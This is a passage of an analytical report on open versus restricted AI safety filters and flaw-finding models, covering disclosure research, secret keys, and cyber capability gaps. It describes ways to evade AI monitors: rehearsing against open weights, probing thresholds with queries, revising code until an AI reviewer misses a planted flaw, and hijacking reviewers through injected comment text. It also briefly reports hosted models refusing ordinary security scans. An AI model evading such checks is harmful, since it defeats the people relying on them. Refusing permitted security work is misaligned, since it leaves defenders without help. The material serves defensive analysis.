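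Whether a developer publishes a filter is poor evidence about which choice is safer. In *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*, Shostack summarises a later paper in which Swire argues that an organisation's incentive to disclose also depends on whether disclosure helps it compete. In his 2001 draft, Swire expects government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more than is best for society.

### What happened when software flaws became public

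*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of possible targets. The total volume of attacks didn't change, but more of them came early in a flaw's life. The effect was stronger when many flaws were being reported at once, which may mean that attackers prefer periods when defenders are busy.

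Early attacks do more damage if defenders haven't yet installed a repair. *Network Security*, a theoretical study of how software companies choose a disclosure policy, points out that updates protect only the customers who install them, while disclosure helps hackers work out what was wrong. The same could happen with an open filter, because comparing its old and new versions would show attackers which inputs the repair was meant to stop.

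The study of software flaws is an imperfect guide to the effects of publishing weights. Attackers can try to exploit a disclosed flaw at once, whereas someone who downloads a filter has to look for its flaws first. Publishing an input that evades the filter would be closer to disclosing a flaw. The flaws that researchers disclosed in full may also have differed from the others in ways that attract attackers. The study covers attacks on targets, so it doesn't measure how much attackers prepared in private. No similar study seems to exist for filters.

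### A system whose only secret is a key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. According to the translation in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience, and its users must be able to change the key at will. An army can replace its keys more easily than a captured cipher system. Petitcolas, who put the original article online, points out that designers should assume the enemy knows the method but don't have to publish it. The principle therefore doesn't directly support releasing weights, but it does mean that a provider shouldn't count on keeping them out of other people's hands.

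An open filter with default settings resembles a cipher machine sold with the same key in every box. A private filter's weights are somewhat like a secret key, since training twice with the same method produces different weights, but they make a poor one. An almost correct key to a good cipher is useless, whereas an approximate copy of a filter can help an attacker. Files that fooled a stand-in for Gmail's private model fooled the real one 35% of the time. All of a provider's customers also depend on the same weights.

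*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says a machine-learning defence can reasonably keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't learn anything about it by querying the system. A defence without such a secret lets attackers practise against it. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested a defence against attackers who spy on AI chips through their power use. The defence changed the attackers' data according to a fixed, public rule and cut one attacking model's accuracy to 45.5%. When the attacker trained on data changed in the same way, accuracy rose to 56.5%. The researchers call this obfuscation and expect a new secret pattern each time to work better.

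Hiding the information attackers use to find inputs that fool a model isn't enough to stop them. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes defences that make a model give misleading signals about which small changes to an input would fool it. Attackers get around these defences by preparing inputs on another model, sometimes with more success than by attacking the defended model directly.

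Other researchers have built the key into the classifier. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) assumes an attacker who knows the design and the training data and can see the output for any input, but doesn't have the key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes a detector that monitors a network's internal values, and a key determines which checks it applies. The defender can respond to an attack by changing the key.

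### Which parts an operator could keep secret

An operator of an open filter can add a secret part of its own. The most useful kind would be quick to replace and different for every operator.

| Secret part | Can the operator replace it quickly? | Does it differ between operators? | What an attacker can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes, in minutes | Only if they change the default | Aim for a score below any likely threshold |
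| Written policy | Yes, but it needs testing again | Usually | Guess the rules |
| Private further training | No, it takes data and computing time | Yes, if each trains its own version | Prepare on the public original |
| Cryptographic key | Only as quickly as it can retrain the filter | Yes, if each trains its own version | Train stand-ins with other keys |
| Second, hosted check | The provider can | No, the provider's customers share it | Test on the live system or a stand-in |

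A threshold does well on both questions but protects very little, and it is easy to discover. An attacker who has the weights can compute the score of any input, so each live verdict can halve the range in which the threshold must lie. Seven such queries would narrow the range to less than 0.01.

A written policy, such as those gpt-oss-safeguard uses, contains more information than a single number. But many services have to tell their users the rules. A gaming forum that bans posts about cheating will say so, which leaves only the exact wording secret. Two forums' policies may also be similar enough that one post can evade both. The attack that McKenzie and colleagues prepared using a stand-in also worked despite different instructions.

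If an operator privately retrains an open model, its weights change and an attacker no longer has an exact copy. How much this helps the operator depends on how much the new version differs from the original. Retraining may not hide which public model the operator started from, as the probes for Llama Guard showed. Nobody seems to have measured how often inputs that evade an open filter also evade privately retrained versions of it.

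A cryptographic key has the best measured result, since files prepared without Gmail's key got past the model only 20% of the time. Replacing this key is harder than replacing a cipher's key, because the model has to be retrained to read files scrambled with the new one. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* also describes replacing its key by retraining the model. Retraining may be practical for a 1 MB file classifier, but much less so for a large language model.

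Giving each organisation its own key greatly reduces how many of them an attacker can get past with one file, even if every key is equally strong. Suppose 1,000 organisations share one key and each prepared file has a 20% chance of beating it. An attacker with an account at one of them can send it files until one gets through, after about five tries on average, and then send that file to the other 999. If each organisation has a different key and the chances are independent, that file will get past only about 200 of them, and the other 800 or so will each see a failed attempt. Swire makes the same point about encryption, where an attacker who steals one person's key has to start again with the next person.

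A second, hosted check is the same for all of the provider's customers, but it forces attackers to test live, where the provider can see them. The defender can also look for inputs that the open filter rates as perfectly safe but the hosted check blocks, since someone may have rehearsed them. If rehearsed inputs have a 10% chance of passing the hosted check and the defender notices only one failure in 100, the attacker gets through before being noticed 92% of the time. If the defender investigates every blocked input of this kind and half of these investigations stop the attacker, the figure falls to 18%.

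The drawback is that the organisation again has to send its messages or files to an outside provider, which may be what it wanted to avoid by running an open filter. It could instead run the second check on its own server with a private model, but then it would have to notice the attacks and retrain the model itself.

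## Defensive models that look for flaws in code

A model that searches software for flaws only has to find each flaw once, whereas a mail filter has to judge every new attachment correctly for as long as attackers keep sending them. Once the developer has repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, an attacker with a copy of the same model gains nothing by finding that flaw.

This advantage applies to software that an organisation already has. Many teams also use AI models to review code that outsiders submit. An outsider can test code on the same model before submitting it, much as an attacker tests an attachment on a filter.

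### Scanning software the defender already has

If a company and an attacker run the same open-weight model on the same program, they will get roughly the same list of flaws, and the outcome depends on who acts on it first. The attacker can't rehearse in the usual sense, because they can't change the company's code to suit the model. If the source code is private, the company also has an easier search, since the attacker has to study the finished program. Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally therefore fits this case better than it fits filters.

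The two lists won't match exactly, because a language model finds different flaws each time. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured this in *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026). It ran five models five times each on a program with 27 known flaws, all cases where the program fails to check that a user is allowed to see a particular record. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 found 16% of the flaws in an average scan and 26%, or seven, over all five scans. Claude Opus 4.8 found 14% in an average scan and only 15% over all five.

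Kimi's figures fit a model that finds three of the flaws in every scan and another four in 30% of scans each. If the defender runs *m* scans and repairs everything they find, and the attacker then runs *n* scans, the chance that the attacker finds at least one of the four still open is

1 − (1 − 0.7^*m* × (1 − 0.7^*n*))^4

| Defender's scans | Attacker succeeds with one scan | Attacker succeeds with ten scans |
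|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 19% | 51% |
| 10 | 3% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Scanning once leaves a defender poorly protected, but after 20 scans almost nothing is left for this attacker to find. Extra scans are cheap. In June 2026, Semgrep put the cost of the open-weight GLM-5.2 at about $0.17 per flaw found.

The calculation leaves out the other 20 flaws, which Kimi never found. If each had a 1% chance of turning up in a scan, five scans could easily have missed them all. After 20 scans by the defender, about 16 would still be open, and an attacker who also ran 20 scans would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of those. This is how many rare bugs can favour the attacker, as Anderson argued, but five scans are too few to tell whether that applies here.

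### What the model misses

An attacker can estimate how many flaws a model can find by comparing two scans, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the scans find *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*. In the example, two average scans find 4.2 flaws each and share about 3.4, so the estimate is about five, but the model can actually find seven. The estimate is too low because the easy flaws turn up in both scans, and it doesn't cover flaws the model can't find at all.

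To learn which flaws a model misses, someone has to run it on programs whose flaws are already known, as Semgrep did with five models. All five missed the same 19 of the 27 flaws. About half of the misses involved checks spread across several parts of the program. The others were simple, and the models had found nearly identical flaws in code for downloading files, the standard example in tutorials. An attacker who learns this knows where a company that relies on such a model probably hasn't looked. The company can learn it too, and send human reviewers there.

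Buying several scanners may not help much, although Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media that using diverse models helps find flaws. On this program, all five models together found eight flaws, one more than Kimi found alone, and Semgrep's own product found two of the 19 that they missed. Semgrep chose its hardest program for the test and says the models find considerably more in others.

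### From a finding to a repair

Defenders lose their advantage if nobody repairs the flaws the model finds. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws and writes working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, seven months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could find repairs for 217 of 37,966 claimed findings, or about 0.6%. Some claims may be duplicates or mistakes, and some repairs may have left no public trace. Google's researchers note in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) that cloud providers often fix such flaws without registering them publicly. Even if the true number of repairs were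 ten times higher, about 94% of the claimed findings would remain unrepaired.

A repair can also help attackers. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, describes how people compare the old and new versions of a program and ask a language model what the change was for. Working exploits for a recent WordPress flaw appeared before its discoverers had published their research. Hiding a security fix among thousands of unrelated changes used to discourage people from looking, but a language model can read through them all. The repair therefore permanently protects only the users who install it, and makes everyone else easier to attack.

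Attackers already exploit flaws that defensive models find. An AI agent made by the security company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. According to Help Net Security, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did within seven. Such attacks are still rare, since Google's researchers saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

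Attacks can even begin before a fix is released. *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, by Che, describes a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, that researchers found in August with an OpenAI model. PHP's developers had a fix by late October, but break-in attempts began days before they could announce it. Che doesn't say whether the attackers found the flaw themselves or heard about it. A week after the announcement, operators had patched over a quarter of the exposed services in the United States and 4% in China.

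### Reviewing code from outsiders

A contributor who has the reviewer's weights and wants to hide a flaw in a submission can revise the code in private until the model no longer flags it, so the six premises about filters also apply here. An open-source project may even publish the reviewer's instructions with its other settings, so the contributor could have an exact copy of the reviewer.

Repeated reviews help less against a contributor who can test code on the reviewer privately than repeated scans help with existing code. If a reviewer catches a hidden flaw 30% of the time, five reviews would catch it 83% of the time. But a contributor who can measure that rate can keep revising the code until the rate falls to 2%, and then five reviews would catch the flaw only about 10% of the time. About 150 private runs without an objection would make the contributor fairly confident that the rate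 was below 2%.

Hosting the reviewer doesn't make this search much easier to notice, because honest developers also submit flawed code and then send slightly altered versions of it. A limit on free reviews would slow the contributor down, but 150 runs are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of queries that AISI's attack on hosted filters needed.

A planted flaw usually has to stay in the code until the attacker can use it, so in the meantime the project can scan everything again with newer models, which the contributor couldn't have rehearsed against. A mail filter lacks this advantage because a malicious attachment can do its harm the day it arrives. Rescanning works only if the project does it before a release containing the flaw reaches users.

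Some evidence suggests AI reviewers would be unreliable against deliberate deception. Semgrep renamed the variables and functions in its test program without changing what the program did, then checked whether each model still reported the flaws it had found before. Opus 4.8 reported all of them, the three open-weight models 83% to 85%, and GPT-5.5 78%. Each model had found only four to seven flaws, so the differences between models may be due to chance. The new names weren't chosen to mislead the models, whereas a contributor who had the weights could keep trying changes until the model missed the flaw.

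A model that reviews code also reads text the contributor wrote, such as comments and descriptions, which may contain instructions meant for the model. Attackers who could revise such instructions often hijacked the web-browsing agents described earlier. Newer models may be harder to hijack. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. These tests involved agents doing other tasks, so hijacking rates for code reviewers could differ.

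### How far open models lag behind

If open models were much worse than closed ones at finding flaws, a defender with a closed model could fix most flaws before attackers could find them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks and also ran the models on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

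AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have overestimated the lag slightly. CAISI likewise put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with Opus 4.6. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months on an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened.

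Open-weight models lag behind the leading models by different amounts in finding flaws and in exploiting them, which a single figure doesn't show. AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models. The US models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

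Open models compare better when the task is to find flaws, although most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security tools. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested models on the same type of flaw as Semgrep's repeated scans. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two points ahead of Claude's coding agent, when neither had help from Semgrep's scaffolding, the software that chooses which code to show the model. Two months later, in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored only 26.8%, so a two-point lead means little.

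*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of Hacktron, reports how many of 15 repaired flaws in a web application each model could rediscover. Other companies' AI tools had originally found all 15, so the test leaves out the flaws that AI tools tend to miss. Tests with planted flaws have the same problem, including one by the firm A Security, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

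| Test | Task | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, June | Find one type of flaw in real code (F1) | GLM-5.2, 39% | Claude Opus 4.6, 37% |
| Semgrep, August | Same | Kimi K3, 37% | Claude Opus 5, 66% |
| Pedhapati and colleagues | Rediscover repaired flaws (weighted by severity) | DeepSeek V4, 69% | GPT-5.5, 89% |
| Infosecurity Magazine, November | Find planted flaws (share per run) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 86% |
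| The Decoder, July | Exploit known browser flaws | Kimi K3, 32% | Leading US models, 76% |

The scaffolding around a model often matters more than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored 89% inside Hacktron's system and 49% inside OpenAI's own coding tool. DeepSeek V4 with Hacktron's system beat GPT-5.5 without it. A company can therefore publish a model's weights, or build on someone else's, and keep private much of what makes its scanner good. Private scaffolding is also useful for a code reviewer, because a contributor who has only the weights can't reproduce the whole review.

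### What admitted defenders gain

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest flaw-finding models to approved organisations. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tries to measure what this access achieves. It compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude, using monthly counts of the flaws they disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026. In simplified form, the effect is

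(Glasswing firms' disclosures after ÷ before) / (Chinese firms' disclosures after ÷ before) − 1

According to a summary reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. That estimate is the effect of access only if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate in the groups with and without access. The firms' own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to 32.

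The gain shrinks to about 40% when the comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms. These firms are more like the Glasswing firms, and many probably had other strong AI models, so the smaller figure may be closer to what the restricted model adds. Anthropic also chose the participants and may have picked firms that were about to search harder anyway.

More disclosures could mean that a firm is removing flaws faster, or just that it is reporting minor ones it used to ignore. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) gives some evidence against the second explanation. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. That count covers many organisations outside Glasswing, and it doesn't show how many users installed the fixes.

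### The dispute over restricted access

The argument for restricting these models is that it gives defenders time. AISI calls the lag of open models a preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A head start of four to seven months is valuable if defenders have to scan and repair first. Users outside the programme also benefit, because the admitted firms include Apple, Microsoft and Google, whose repairs reach anyone who installs updates.

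Even open-weight developers see some value in giving defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before it published the weights. Restricting hosted models may also slow the progress of open ones. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at exploitation because its developer trained it on answers from Claude, which refuses advanced hacking requests. The US government has accused the developer of such copying, but the link between the copying and the model's test results is speculation.

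Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues against restricting access to capable models in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. She says defenders need the same abilities as attackers to judge how serious a flaw is and how to fix it. Defenders are also short of people and money, and small organisations have the fewest resources. She presents the case for restriction as well, which is that a capable model reduces the expertise an attack requires, so restricting it limits how many people can carry one out, even if it can't stop the most determined. She compares restricted access to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders.

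*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team that asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for a security scan and was refused by both, as happened to Hugging Face on a larger scale. Pedhapati and colleagues are more worried about a hosted model that quietly stops doing security work well, because customers can't tell why. Other organisations can't send their code to a provider at all. SRLabs, a security firm, found that a small open model running on a laptop with good scaffolding reported about as many findings as leading hosted models on two applications, but that comparison doesn't show how many were correct.

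Baloo advises companies to assume that attackers already have capable models. Results since summer give her some support. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model in the security firm Irregular's tests. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox.

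Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start, because GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of critical flaws, including the one in PHP, then followed in October. He still expects existing problems to speed up rather than a disaster, but says he is nervous about that view. A month or two is a short time to judge by, and Lambert gives no evidence that attackers used GLM-5.3 in the October cases.

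In December, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open models catch up within four to seven months, defenders have until roughly the middle of 2027 to use the better closed models on their own software. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, which is far faster than Garrity's count suggests for Glasswing.
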